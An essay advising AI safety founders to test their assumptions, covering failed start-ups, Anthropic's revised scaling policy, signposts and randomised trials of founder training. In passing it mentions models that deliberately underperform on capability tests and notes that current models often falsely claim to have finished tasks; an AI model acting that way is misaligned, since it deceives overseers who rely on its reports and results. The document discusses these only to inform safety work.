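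In November 2021 he gave the venture a 20 per cent chance of success. He put in about $55,000 of his own money and took no salary, and the Long-Term Future Fund added $50,000. In the spring of 2022 a personal contact helped him sell a first project to a large company for $1,300 a month, and his confidence grew. The client was very satisfied, but its automation department then started a rival project. The people who would have used Elverlin's full product were enthusiastic, but the man who had to approve the purchase said he had no time to decide, and stalled for a month.

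By mid-April 2023 the client wasn't going to commit, Microsoft was planning to put language models into Office, and experiments with GPT-4 suggested that GPT-3's mistakes came from its limited ability rather than a general flaw. Elverlin closed the business after 18 months.

This customer was paying for software that checked Word documents, and the project didn't supply the data Elverlin wanted. A paying customer is usually good evidence of demand, but his plan depended on a company sharing its data in return for automation. He could have tested that assumption in the spring of 2022 by asking for 100 real emails and written permission to study them. In the same meeting, he could have asked who would approve the full project and whether any other department was planning something similar.

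A commenter suggested that Elverlin could have tested demand by doing the office work by hand. Elverlin replied that speed was a big part of what he was selling. But he thought the client would probably have accepted a slower service for the first few months, and that the team might then have "failed faster". Doing the work by hand would also have postponed their trouble with login systems and Microsoft's cloud software.

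He could have begun testing the research assumption in 2021 by comparing how GPT-3 models of different sizes handled the difficult cases, which would have taken a few days. If the larger models handled more cases than the smaller ones, the problem was probably a lack of ability that the next model would reduce. If every model failed every case, he would have had to wait for a stronger one.

He had good reason to test early because he thought success was unlikely. Suppose a bad plan would have taken 18 months to fail, and a test could have exposed it after three. With an 80 per cent chance that the plan was bad, the test would have saved him 12 months on average.

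### The limits of hindsight

Knowing which assumption failed makes it easy to recommend the right test. At the start, Mehta and Elverlin might each have listed thirty doubtful assumptions, and testing each one for a week would have taken more than half a year. Their accounts show that some of the tests were quick, but not that a sensible founder would have chosen them first.

Founders can also be wrong about why they failed. *RAISE post-mortem*, by toonalfrink, describes a failed project to produce an AI safety course. In November 2021, when a similar course in Cambridge looked likely to succeed, toonalfrink added a note to explain the difference. toonalfrink now thought the main reason was that the Cambridge organisers used existing readings, while RAISE had tried to write its own material. This mattered more than money, time or senior staff, in toonalfrink's view. Nobody at RAISE had thought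 of using existing readings, and toonalfrink might never have noticed this without the second course.

We also hear from only one side. Mehta showed his account to both former co-founders before publishing it, but he chose not to explain the break-ups. Elverlin's client is anonymous, and may have had reasons for choosing its own project that it never told him. Readers can also disagree about the lessons. Mehta regrets refusing to give funders an invented figure for how much his work would reduce the risk of extinction, but a commenter replied that refusing was perfectly reasonable.

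Most failed projects publish nothing, so nobody knows how typical these two are. We would also need to know how often successful organisations had the same problems. Suppose half of start-ups fail. If 70 per cent of failed start-ups lost a co-founder, but so did 60 per cent of successful ones, losing a co-founder would raise a start-up's chance of failure only from 50 to 54 per cent. Founders can still add assumptions from the accounts to their own lists.

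### Signposts

Neither Mehta nor Elverlin could have run an experiment to find out what Anthropic or Microsoft would release a year later. For an assumption like that, a founder needs what RAND calls a signpost, an outside event to watch for. In 2021, Elverlin could have written that his research question would no longer be worth pursuing if the next large model handled half of the cases GPT-3 got wrong.

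Like a stop rule, a signpost needs a date and a response agreed in advance. Without these, the founders will read about the event and feel uneasy, but they won't change their plans.

### When Anthropic dropped its pledge

Many AI safety plans relied on AI companies keeping their promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, required the company to put stricter safeguards in place if a model became capable enough to be dangerous in a specified way, such as by helping people make biological weapons. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fall behind.

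Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change by arguing that if one developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model if the company has a significant lead and can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained, or if all its serious competitors can make such a case and it hasn't matched them. In April, Anthropic (2026) added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it should.

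A plan based on "Anthropic must pause" failed that day, while one based on "Anthropic might pause" became weaker but was still viable. Founders who had written only "companies will act responsibly" couldn't have told which assumption their plan relied on.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. He helped METR develop the idea in 2023 and later led the work on version 3 at Anthropic. He remembers the aims as pushing companies to work harder on safeguards, trying out practices that governments could later require, and building agreement about the risks. In its first post on the idea, METR had even suggested clauses that would let a company carry on if others rushed ahead.

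Other people had understood the policy differently. One commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that it bound the company. Another said that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky accepted that this was probably partly true, but was surprised at how few specific examples he had seen. Whoever is right, the practical lesson for founders is to read the document itself and find out who can change it. Anthropic's board can change this policy after consulting a trust that oversees the company.

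The earlier revisions could have served as signposts. In October 2024 Anthropic doubled the interval between its full evaluations from three months to six. In March 2025 it gave up a commitment to define the tests for each level of danger before its models reached the level below. In May 2025, the same month it first activated its stricter safeguards, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its security had to stop. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and it tightened other parts of the policy. But a founder who had chosen "the company loosens a commitment shortly before it has to meet it" as a signpost would have reviewed the plan nine months before Anthropic dropped the pledge.

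One critic guessed that about 60 per cent of the field's talent and money had gone into plans for conditional promises of this kind, though others thought that figure too high. Even if it was half that, a funder who had backed ten such organisations was in one respect betting on a single idea. *Have we already lost?* (2026), by one of the people who first proposed these policies, says that unilateral promises from companies now seem unlikely to hold.

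### Anthropic's review of its own theory

Anthropic (2026) also published a review of the theory of change behind the policy, which had four parts:

- The policy would make the company itself work harder on safeguards. Anthropic thinks this worked, and cites the classifiers it built to block help with chemical and biological weapons.
- Other companies would copy it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish such frameworks.
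- A model that crossed a threshold would persuade other companies and governments of the danger. This mostly failed, because Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one.
- By the time the most demanding safeguards were necessary, governments would be helping. This hasn't happened. The American government has put competitiveness and growth first.

Anthropic is assessing itself here, so the successes it reports deserve some caution. Karnofsky gives some support to the first of these, saying the company wouldn't have become so good at blocking attempts to get round its safeguards without something like the policy, though he isn't sure the result was worth the effort.

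Anthropic's thresholds were much like signposts, each with a response attached, and they failed in two ways that a founder can avoid. First, they were ambiguous. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that it is high. Second, the response was so burdensome that the people judging whether a model had crossed a threshold had a reason to say it hadn't, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as a perverse incentive. Founders should therefore choose events that a stranger could check, let somebody outside the organisation decide unclear cases, and write down only responses they would carry out.

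### A plan with several routes: METR

METR was close to the idea of conditional promises from the beginning, but it had other ways of being useful. In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024), METR's co-founder says its basic mission is to "have the world not be taken by surprise by dangerous AI stuff happening".

In the discussion of version 3, a contributor who hires for METR set out its theory of change in more detail. METR tries to keep assessing how dangerous current and near-future systems are, and to explain this without campaigning. The contributor gave three ways this could reduce the risk. Governments may become much more willing to act, and will then need good information. METR can independently review companies' safeguards and find problems the companies have missed. It can also make companies more likely to disclose serious incidents, and make it more likely that somebody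 analyses those incidents well.

None of these requires a company to pause on its own. But the second depends on companies letting METR in, which is also voluntary, so METR would need a signpost for that too. The contributor believed the theory had stayed much the same throughout METR's existence, but admitted that memory was unreliable and that METR might once have put more weight on conditional promises.

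METR's theory is harder to refute because it has several routes, as with AI Safety Camp's five mechanisms. The critic who gave the 60 per cent figure said he was "honestly confused" about how METR's measurements were supposed to make the world better, though he thought helping people understand AI was probably good anyway. METR could answer him by naming a decision that its work should have influenced by a certain date.

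### How quickly assumptions about AI expire

Many founders plan as if AI systems will stay about as capable as they are now. METR tracks AI progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human expert. In mid-2025 that was about an hour and had been doubling every seven months, according to *The most important graph in AI right now*, an interview with Barnes. A year later the UK's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), and Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), both put the doubling time at about four months. At that rate task length grows eightfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the older rate.

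Coordinal and AISafety.com each lasted about 18 months. In that time, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about sixfold if it doubled every seven months, and more than twentyfold if it doubled every four.

Suppose the founders of the imaginary non-profit want to build a test from tasks that take an expert eight hours, when models can complete half of the tasks that take an expert one hour. Models need three doublings to complete half of the eight-hour tasks. If each doubling takes seven months, models will reach that point in 21 months, so a test that takes nine months to build will be useful for a year. If each takes four months, the test will be useful for only three months. The founders would do better to build a small version in six weeks and keep adding harder tasks.

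Studies of people also go out of date. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial of whether its models would help somebody make a biological weapon, and reports that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Measures of progress can become outdated too. METR has warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything beyond about 16 hours.

Some assumptions go out of date more slowly. Elverlin's difficulty with a purchasing department could happen regardless of what AI models can do, and so could a quarrel between co-founders. Founders can mark the assumptions about what AI can or can't do and review those every four months, and the others once a year.

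The non-profit's list of signposts might look like this:

| Assumption | Signpost | Review date | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer will hold back a model that fails our test | A developer loosens a written safety commitment, or releases a model despite a bad result | 1 December 2026, then every two months | Lower the chance of a changed decision from 0.4 to 0.2, and offer the test to regulators |
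| Our hardest tasks are beyond current models | Any public model completes a third of them | After each major release, and at least every four months | Write harder tasks before testing another model |
| AI companies won't build an equivalent test | One of them publishes a test that covers half of our tasks | 1 February 2027, then every three months | Keep only the parts that need an independent tester |
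| A government will require outside testing | Such a law takes effect in at least one large market | 31 December 2027 | If there is no such law, drop regulators from the plan |

The response in the first row halves the plan's overall chance of changing a release decision, from 0.06 to 0.03. That may be enough reason to drop the plan, but the founders should first check whether the same event created an opportunity. Version 3 also requires Anthropic to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and, in some circumstances, to have outsiders review those reports. The reviewers might want an independent test, and the founders could send a few emails to find out.

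The last row needs a fixed deadline because its signpost may never appear. If no government requires outside testing, no announcement will prompt the founders to change their plan.

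## Randomised trials of founders who test their assumptions

The histories of closed organisations can't show whether founders who test their assumptions do better than founders who don't. Mehta might have failed even with more tests, and no identical organisation exists to compare with Coordinal. The premortem experiments and the studies of mentors' ratings don't show this either, because they measured how people judge a plan and how well outsiders predict success. To find out, researchers have to teach some founders, chosen at random, to test their assumptions, and then track both those founders and the rest.

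### The first trial

Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues (2020), in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, ran a randomised trial with 116 Italian start-ups. All the founders attended ten sessions on how to get feedback from the market and judge whether their idea was feasible. The researchers taught one randomly chosen group to do this as a scientist would, and collected data on every start-up 16 times over about a year.

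*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) describes the training in more detail. Both groups learned to use a one-page chart with nine boxes for a company's customers, costs, revenue and so on. The control group filled it in and discussed it. The treated group also had to explain why what they had written would produce something customers valued, and turn that explanation into hypotheses that could be false. Both groups then learned to run interviews, surveys and experiments. The control group could use these however it liked, while the treated group had to use them to test its hypotheses.

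One founder in the treatment group of a later trial sold consumer electronics. His theory was that customers don't understand technology and only want their particular problem solved. If so, a memory card advertised as the solution for a specific device should outsell one advertised as a product. When he tested this, the cards with the new adverts sold much better, and memory cards grew to a third of his business.

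According to the Innovation Growth Lab, one of the funders of this research, about 80 per cent of the content was the same for both groups, and all the founders heard about the value of evidence, experiments and changing course. The trial therefore measures how much a written theory and explicit hypotheses add to the usual advice to go out and test, rather than comparing founders who test with founders who don't.

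The clearest effect was on radical pivots, which the researchers defined as major changes to what a company offers or whom it serves. Treated founders made, on average, about one more radical pivot for every four firms. They also seemed more likely to abandon their idea, by 3.5 percentage points, but with 116 firms the estimate was very uncertain. The data were compatible with anything from about 11 points lower to 18 points higher.

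### Four trials and 759 firms

The researchers repeated the trial three times and pooled the results of all four. The two Milan trials mostly involved firms outside high technology, the Turin trial involved technology start-ups, and the London trial included some established small firms. The table shows the difference the scientific training made. The figure in brackets is the p-value, the chance of a difference at least that large if the training had no effect.

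| Trial | Firms | Abandoned the idea (percentage points) | Radical pivots per firm | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 (0.65) | +0.26 (0.02) | +€10,799 (0.13) |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 (0.04) | +0.01 (0.86) | +€1,517 (0.14) |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 (0.08) | −0.47 (0.19) | +€3,254 (0.03) |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 (0.04) | −0.04 (0.59) | +€12,228 (0.16) |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 (0.001) | −0.05 (0.49) | +€6,999 (0.03) |

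The most convincing effect is on whether firms abandon their ideas. About 39 per cent of treated firms gave up their project during the study, compared with about 29 per cent of the control group, and the difference is similar in all three new trials. Among firms still going at any given time, treated firms were about 1.4 times as likely as control firms to stop.

The first trial found that treated founders pivoted more, but this didn't hold up in the pooled data. There, the average number of pivots was about the same in both groups, but treated founders were 8.3 percentage points more likely to pivot exactly once and 3.7 points less likely to pivot more than twice. Camuffo and colleagues suggest that a theory helps founders rank their ideas at the start, so after one good change of direction they see less reason to try another. This is plausible, but they developed the explanation after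 seeing the results. An earlier draft of the replication, also titled *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, reported that the training led to fewer pivots. Because the finding has changed across the three papers, it isn't a reliable guide to how often founders should change direction.

FORRT, which keeps a public record of replications, lists this replication as successful. That is fair for the finding about abandoning ideas, but the replication isn't independent. Three of the first trial's four authors also worked on the second paper, and the pooled figures include the original 116 firms. The instructors also knew which group they were teaching, though the researchers reduced this problem by having each instructor teach both groups and by supervising the sessions.

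### Why giving up more often can be good

A training programme can help founders by making them quit, because those who drop a bad idea early can spend the time they save on something better. In a post for the Innovation Growth Lab, the researchers call founders who pursue bad ideas "confused" and those who miss good ones "unimaginative", and argue that the scientific approach reduces both mistakes.

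Whether the extra quitting helped depends on which ideas the founders dropped. The training made about ten more founders in every 100 give up. Suppose, as in the earlier example on the value of a test, that continuing with a good plan gains 60 and continuing with a bad one loses 40. If six of those ten founders had bad plans, the training avoided losses of 6 × 40 = 240 but gave up gains of 4 × 60 = 240, so it made no difference. It helped only if at least seven of the ten had bad plans.

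The trials don't directly show whether founders mostly dropped bad ideas, because nobody can observe what an abandoned start-up would have earned. Camuffo and colleagues think the training made founders search more efficiently for good ideas and demand better reasons before committing to one. Demanding better reasons could, on its own, make founders give up good ideas as well as bad ones. The best evidence that they mostly dropped bad ones is that the trained group still earned more in total than the control group.

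### How solid is the revenue result?

On average, treated firms earned about €7,000 more than control firms, which averaged roughly €12,000. This difference is much less certain than the effect on quitting. Many firms earned nothing, and one earned €1.49 million, enough on its own to raise its group's average by about €3,900.

Because revenue varied so much, a plain comparison of the two averages would have a margin of error of about €12,000. The p-value of 0.03 comes from an analysis that adjusts for differences between instructors and trials, and treats firms with the same instructor and type of training as a cluster when estimating the error. This method can overstate certainty if there are few clusters. But all four trials found higher revenue in the treated group, which would happen one time in sixteen if the training had no effect.

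Leaving out firms that quit can distort the comparison. Suppose each group has 100 firms and earns €1.6 million in total, and the firms that quit earned nothing. If 29 control firms and 39 treated firms quit, the average survivor earns about €22,500 in the control group and €26,200 in the treated group. The training would seem to raise revenue by 16 per cent, even though both groups earned the same total. Camuffo and colleagues avoided this mistake by keeping all 759 firms in the analysis.

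The trial's figures may understate the benefit of quitting early, because they include only four months of sales for a founder who quits in month four and leave out what she earns in her next job. Other founders may stop answering the researchers' calls. If failing founders did this more often in the control group than in the treated group, where they had learned to see quitting as a reasonable decision, the trial would exaggerate the training's effect on quitting. The researchers describe in an appendix how they dealt with missing firms, but no adjustment can fully make up for the missing answers.

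The follow-up was also short, at up to 16 months in Italy and nine in London, so the trials could barely distinguish an idea that takes five years to succeed from one that never does.

### Studies without random assignment

Leatherbee and Katila (2020), in *The lean startup method*, followed 152 teams through I-Corps, an eight-week programme in which the US National Science Foundation teaches scientists to turn their inventions into businesses. The programme uses the lean start-up method, in which founders write down hypotheses about their business and interview customers to check them. The teams recorded their hypotheses and interviews every week and typically did close to 100 interviews in all.

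Teams that did more interviews in one week settled more of their assumptions in the next, and also thought of more new hypotheses. But writing more hypotheses didn't lead to more interviews, so listing assumptions may not bring a founder any closer to testing them. The effects of interviewing were small. In one of the paper's models, ten extra interviews in a week, about double the usual number, were associated with about 13 per cent more settled assumptions the week after, which is less than half an assumption.

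Teams with an MBA graduate wrote fewer hypotheses and were slower to settle them, but seemed to learn more from each interview. The paper's explanation is that business schools teach people to analyse a problem before acting, which makes them sceptical of the method but better at interpreting what customers say. Only about twenty teams, 14 per cent of the total, had an MBA graduate, so the evidence for this difference is limited.

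Every team took the same course, so the study can't show whether the course helped them. Teams that interviewed more also founded more companies and employed more people over the next 18 months, but this may be because they were keener and had better inventions. Leatherbee and Katila counted an assumption as settled when the team stopped treating it as a question, so a team that had convinced itself of something false would count as making progress. They acknowledge that this measure can't show whether what a team learned was valuable.

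Koning, Hasan and Chatterji (2022), in *Experimentation and Start-up Performance*, studied A/B testing, in which a company shows randomly chosen users one of two versions of something and compares the results. The sample covered more than 35,000 high-tech start-ups founded between 2008 and 2013, according to *Scientific approach to testing ideas helps startups fail and scale faster* (2021). Relatively few start-ups adopted A/B testing, but those that did improved their performance by 30 to 100 per cent after a year of use. In an earlier version, Koning and colleagues (2019) reported that young companies that adopted it failed faster, while older ones were more likely to grow. The faster failures fit the trials' finding that testing can help founders to stop.

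The sample is much larger than those in the trials, but the start-ups chose whether and when to adopt A/B testing. Koning and colleagues used the timing of adoption, which helps to separate the effect of testing from lasting differences between companies. This method can't rule out the effects of other things that changed at the same time. For example, a start-up that has just raised money might hire an ambitious product manager, who introduces A/B testing and also improves the product in other ways.

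Few AI safety organisations could use the method on their main product, because a company needs to show each version to about 8,000 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in sign-ups from 5 to 6 per cent. A fellowship could test its adverts this way, but a group with a dozen possible customers has too few people to test on.

### Looking under the streetlight

In *Lean startup and the business model*, Felin, Gambardella and colleagues (2020) argue that quick tests steer founders towards ideas that are easy to test. Customers can react at once to a slightly better version of something they already use, but they are poor judges of a product unlike anything they know. Founders who follow customers' reactions will therefore favour small improvements that competitors can also see. In their view, the most valuable ideas rarely allow a quick and obvious experiment.

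This is a serious problem for AI safety, where founders can easily measure adoption but mostly can't measure effectiveness. Suppose the imaginary non-profit has two ideas: a dashboard that helps companies document their safety checks, and a detector for models that deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities. Companies can say within a week whether they want the dashboard. The detector might take a year to build and might work only on current models. If the founders choose whichever idea gets good results sooner, they will build the dashboard, even if it does nothing to reduce the risk.

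Felin and colleagues argue that founders should state a theory first and use it to choose their tests, including expensive ones. They compare a theory to a flashlight, which can be pointed at places the streetlight doesn't reach. The non-profit might start from the theory that developers delay a release only when a bad result would expose them to legal action. It would then interview developers in places with strict laws and places with lax ones, and compare their answers. Without the theory, it might interview whoever replied first and learn only that some of them were interested.

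They cite the first Milan trial as initial support, and it does show that a theory can add something to ordinary advice about testing. But Gambardella is an author of both the criticism and the trial, and the trial didn't measure whether treated founders chose more original ideas. Much of the rest of their case relies on well-known remarks, such as the one usually credited to Henry Ford about customers wanting a faster horse. They also accept that quick tests suit some products and that the best approach depends on the industry.

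Leatherbee and Katila reply that interviews helped teams think of new hypotheses, so talking to customers doesn't simply trap founders in their first idea. This answers only part of the criticism, since a new hypothesis can still be a small one. The two sides have since moved closer. In *A scientific method for startups* (2024), Felin and his co-authors strongly endorse the lean start-up movement's message that founders should act like scientists.

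One of Felin and colleagues' suggestions would work badly in AI safety. They suggest that when customers can't judge an idea, founders look at whether talented people leave good jobs to join the company and whether anybody funds it. AI safety is a small field where employees and funders read the same essays, so both may back an organisation for the same mistaken reason.

In *Lean Hypotheses and Effectual Commitments*, Sarasvathy distinguishes the scientific method from what founders do. She is known for the idea that founders start with the skills and contacts they have and help to create their market, instead of predicting one that already exists. This can apply to policy groups too. If an official says she has no power to delay a release, the group has found a false assumption, but it may also have found a reason to campaign for a law that gives her that power.

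### What carries over to AI safety

The trials show that founders can learn to reason this way from a short course. Research assistants phoned the founders about every four weeks and scored how scientifically they made decisions, on a scale from 0 to 5. The training raised the average score by about 0.3, so it changed their habits only a little. Learning the method doesn't depend on making a profit, so AI safety founders could probably learn it as well as anyone, though many are already researchers and may have less to learn.

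The effect on quitting probably carries over to AI safety founders when the bad news is about adoption, because developers can refuse a safety test as clearly as shoppers can refuse a memory card. It is less likely to carry over when the doubt is about effectiveness. In that case founders have no sales figures to help them distinguish good projects from bad ones, so training that makes them more sceptical will make them doubt both. They may then drop the projects with the least visible results, such as work on models that don't exist yet.

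A pivot has the same weakness. If companies ignore the non-profit's detector but ask for a dashboard, its founders may make one focused pivot, as the trained founders tended to, and end up with a popular product that doesn't reduce the risk. Before they switch, they should check how adoption of the dashboard would lead, step by step, to lower risk, because the interviews that prompted the pivot provide no evidence about this.

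Revenue doesn't measure success for an AI safety organisation. At best, the revenue result suggests that training might increase adoption, which wouldn't necessarily increase impact. If founders gained 50% more users by switching to an idea that was a third less effective per user, their impact would stay the same.

An AI safety incubator could run its own trial, but it would need about 350 founders in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in quitting from 29 to 39 per cent. Catalyze's pilot had eleven organisations. Several incubators could use the same training and pool their cohorts over some years. They could also ask reviewers who didn't know which founders had received the training to judge each abandoned project from its written plan. Those judgements would be as fallible as other expert opinion, but they would give some indication of whether the extra founders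 who quit were right to quit.

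## How testing can mislead or do harm

Founders who write good hypotheses can still test the wrong ones or explain away the results. Some tests also do harm whatever the result. These problems can affect interviews, experiments and pilots, and every safeguard against them has a drawback.

### Passing the easy tests

Suppose the non-profit's founders spend six months testing adoption. The interviews go well, two companies try the prototype, and one asks for a second run. The founders raise their estimate of the chance that somebody will run their test from 0.5 to 0.9. They have passed all three tests, but the overall chance of changing a release decision has only risen from 0.06 to 0.108, and it would be 0.12 even if adoption were certain. All three tests concerned adoption, and none of them showed whether delaying a release makes anyone safer.

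Before each test, founders should write down which figure it could change, and how much the overall chance would rise if the test went perfectly. They could also reserve a third of their testing time for effectiveness. The non-profit might look for three occasions when a company delayed a model, and ask what the company did in the extra months. If the company then released the same model with the same safeguards, the delay probably achieved little. But three cases described by people involved are weak evidence, and collecting them takes weeks that the non-profit could have used to win another user.

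### Explaining away a bad result

Motivated reasoning is the habit of looking harder for faults in evidence we dislike than in evidence we like. If seven of eight developers refuse to try a prototype, the founders may say that they asked in a busy month or wrote to the wrong people. Either could be true, but if six had agreed, the founders probably wouldn't have asked whether an unusually quiet month explained it.

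The non-profit's stop rule, which required two agreements out of eight, was worth about 13 in the earlier example. It would be worth about half as much if the founders explained away half of all failures, and nothing if they explained away every failure.

Psychologists use the term escalation of commitment for continuing to invest in a failing course of action. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* lists possible causes, including overconfidence, money already spent, the embarrassment of admitting failure and the need to justify the original choice. All four may apply to a founder who has left a job and announced a new organisation.

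Having made the original choice may affect people's later decisions less than is commonly believed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) repeated a classic 1976 experiment with 400 people. Participants split an imaginary $20 million between two divisions of a company, one of which had already received $10 million. Some had chosen that division themselves, while others learned that a colleague had. When the chosen division had done badly, the people who had chosen it gave it $8.4 million on average, compared with $7.0 million from the others. They also favoured their own choice when it had done well.

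In the 1976 study, bad results made people invest more, but in the replication, people invested less after bad results. Another experiment in the same paper, about a bet on when a bus would arrive, found no evidence that responsibility for the first decision made people persist. No real money was at stake in either experiment, so they don't show how strong the bias is in someone whose salary depends on the answer.

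Studies disagree about how much a stop rule helps. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) found that setting a minimum target in advance was one of the most effective ways to reduce escalation. But *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* reports that in experiments on failing product launches, rules that senior executives wrote for themselves at launch didn't help much. Committing to a ready-made rule worked better, and bringing in a new person to make the decision worked slightly better still, but nothing removed the bias completely.

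Founders who write their own stop rule should therefore not rely on it too much. Under the non-profit's rule, an outside adviser judges unclear answers. It would be safer to let the adviser also set the threshold and decide whether the project stops. But the adviser knows less about the project, so might end a good one.

Simonson and Staw also found that people escalated their commitment less when a bad outcome was less threatening. A funder could promise two months' salary to any founder who stops under an agreed rule. This would probably cost less than another year of a project that has already failed.

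### When a measure becomes the goal

Founders can't measure how much they reduce the risk, so they choose something they can count. People then work to increase the count, and it stops tracking risk reduction, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If the non-profit judges its staff by how many models they test, they will soon prefer old models, whose makers readily agree to testing. The total could double without the staff testing any model that a company was about to release.

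A measure can also mislead when nobody is trying to game it. Suppose the founders score ten possible projects and pick the highest, and the scores have a correlation of 0.5 with real impact. The winner's score will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above average, but its impact will be only about 0.8 above, because part of its lead comes from errors in the score.

The comments on Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* include an argument about whether the quality of MATS participants had fallen. Kidd said that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had consistently risen. A critic thought that the typical participant had been getting worse for several cohorts, and that half of participants could no longer explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd rejected that last claim. Someone who had attended both the fourth and the eighth programmes guessed that quality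 had slipped slightly, but remembered more very weak participants in the fourth.

The critic suspected that the ratings had risen because MATS had added mentors who mainly wanted machine-learning skill, and asked to see each mentor's ratings over time. Kidd agreed that more mentors now cared mostly about carrying out research, but saw this as an advantage. Even accurate ratings would not settle the argument, which was about what MATS should try to produce.

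One safeguard is to keep a second measure that nobody's pay or reputation depends on. Every three months, an outsider could pick three of the non-profit's test runs at random and ask each company what it did with the result. Each check would take a few days, and three runs are too few to show a trend, but the checks would soon reveal that most of the models were old.

### Plans written for a funder

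A commenter on Transformer's article about insularity said that theories of impact are often built to suit a particular funder, such as one that wants a set number of people to move into full-time AI safety work. One reason to expect this, according to a commenter on Kidd's essay, is that AI safety non-profits have no market to correct them and get most of their feedback from funders, AI companies and what is prestigious in the Bay Area.

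Suppose the non-profit needs money for its prototype, and the only open grant is for training. The founders add a course for 20 testers a year and make it the main part of the plan. They shorten the step from a bad test result to a delayed release to half a sentence, because it was the weakest part of the plan. A year later they have trained 20 testers and the funder is satisfied, but nobody has asked a developer whether the test would change anything.

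Founders can write and date their theory of change before they read any call for proposals, then compare it with the version they send. The funder's copy can be shorter, but it should contain the same riskiest assumptions and the same stop rule. Founders who include these may lose the grant to a rival that leaves its weak assumptions out. The reader's solution was to have several sources of income, including paid work unrelated to the research. This protects a founder's independence, but the reader admitted it takes time and energy.

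### Too many tests, or one weak one

Founders who take all the advice about testing seriously may give up a good idea too early. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* describes both this error and that of persisting too long with a bad idea.

Suppose the non-profit's founders won't start until their plan has passed five independent tests, and that 80 per cent of good plans and 30 per cent of bad ones pass each test. Almost no bad plans would pass all five, but only 33 per cent of good ones would. At two months each, the tests would also take ten months. At the faster rate of AI progress given earlier, that would leave the founders two months to build and use their test of eight-hour tasks.

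Dropping a well-supported idea because it failed one weak test is a mistake. If the founders had solid grounds for putting their plan's chance of success at 0.8, failing one of these tests would lower it to 0.53. That is still above the break-even point of 0.4, so they should carry on. But overconfident founders can use the same calculation as an excuse to carry on.

Founders can learn some things only by starting an organisation. Kidd argues that founding, like research, is best learned by doing, and no interview will show how two co-founders behave when the money is running out.

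A reasonable compromise is for founders to limit testing time and to decide before each test whether they could repeat it once after a failure, and what they would have to change. With a limit, they will sometimes start with an important question still open. They could also use a repeat to avoid their stop rule, so the adviser should decide whether it is justified.

### When the test itself does harm

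To find out whether a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, the non-profit has to know where amateurs get stuck. If it published its questions to see whether developers would use them, anybody could read them as a list of the difficult steps.

A test can also damage trust. If founders show an official an unfinished result to see whether she finds it useful, she may repeat it to her minister. If the result turns out to be wrong, she will probably ignore their next email, and perhaps emails from other AI safety groups too.

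Tests can also speed up AI development, because developers can use a set of hard tasks to train a model as well as to test it. The commenter on Kidd's essay who worried about start-ups selling training environments imagined one that trains models to navigate Wikipedia. Its makers would say it reduces hallucinations, but it would really just make the model more capable. Another commenter thought some environments would help, such as those that train models to lie less about whether they have finished a task. Current models often tell such lies, which makes it harder to spot a model that lies as part of a plan.

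The non-profit could test demand with harmless questions of similar difficulty and keep the real ones private. But a company that likes the harmless questions may not want the real ones, and outsiders can't check the private questions.

### The unilateralist's curse

A founder who thinks a release is safe should ask who else could have made it and chose not to. Suppose ten groups have each written the same dangerous set of questions. Releasing it would do harm, but each group has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging it as safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent, the same as for the ten funders and the bad plan. With N groups that each have a chance p of making the mistake, the formula is

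1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It can happen even when no one is selfish or unusually careless. In their example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but only one had to think it a good idea. Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two in 1859, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

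The simplest remedy is to let one group decide for all ten. Even if they choose it by an arbitrary rule, the chance of a harmful release falls to 10 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of letting the tallest person decide. A majority vote would do far better if the groups' mistakes were independent, because at least six groups would have to make the same mistake, which would happen about once in 7,000 times. But if all ten groups trust the same expert and always make the same mistakes, the chance of a harmful release is still 10 per cent with a vote.

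Giving every group a veto would cause the opposite problem. If each group has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a safe and useful release as dangerous, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will block it.

Founders who can't consult the others can still be more cautious. They can assume that everybody else considered the same release and decided against it, and then ask whether it still seems safe. In one of the paper's models, a person deciding alone should go ahead if the estimated benefit is above zero. If four people could each act, each should go ahead only if their estimate is at least as large as a typical error.

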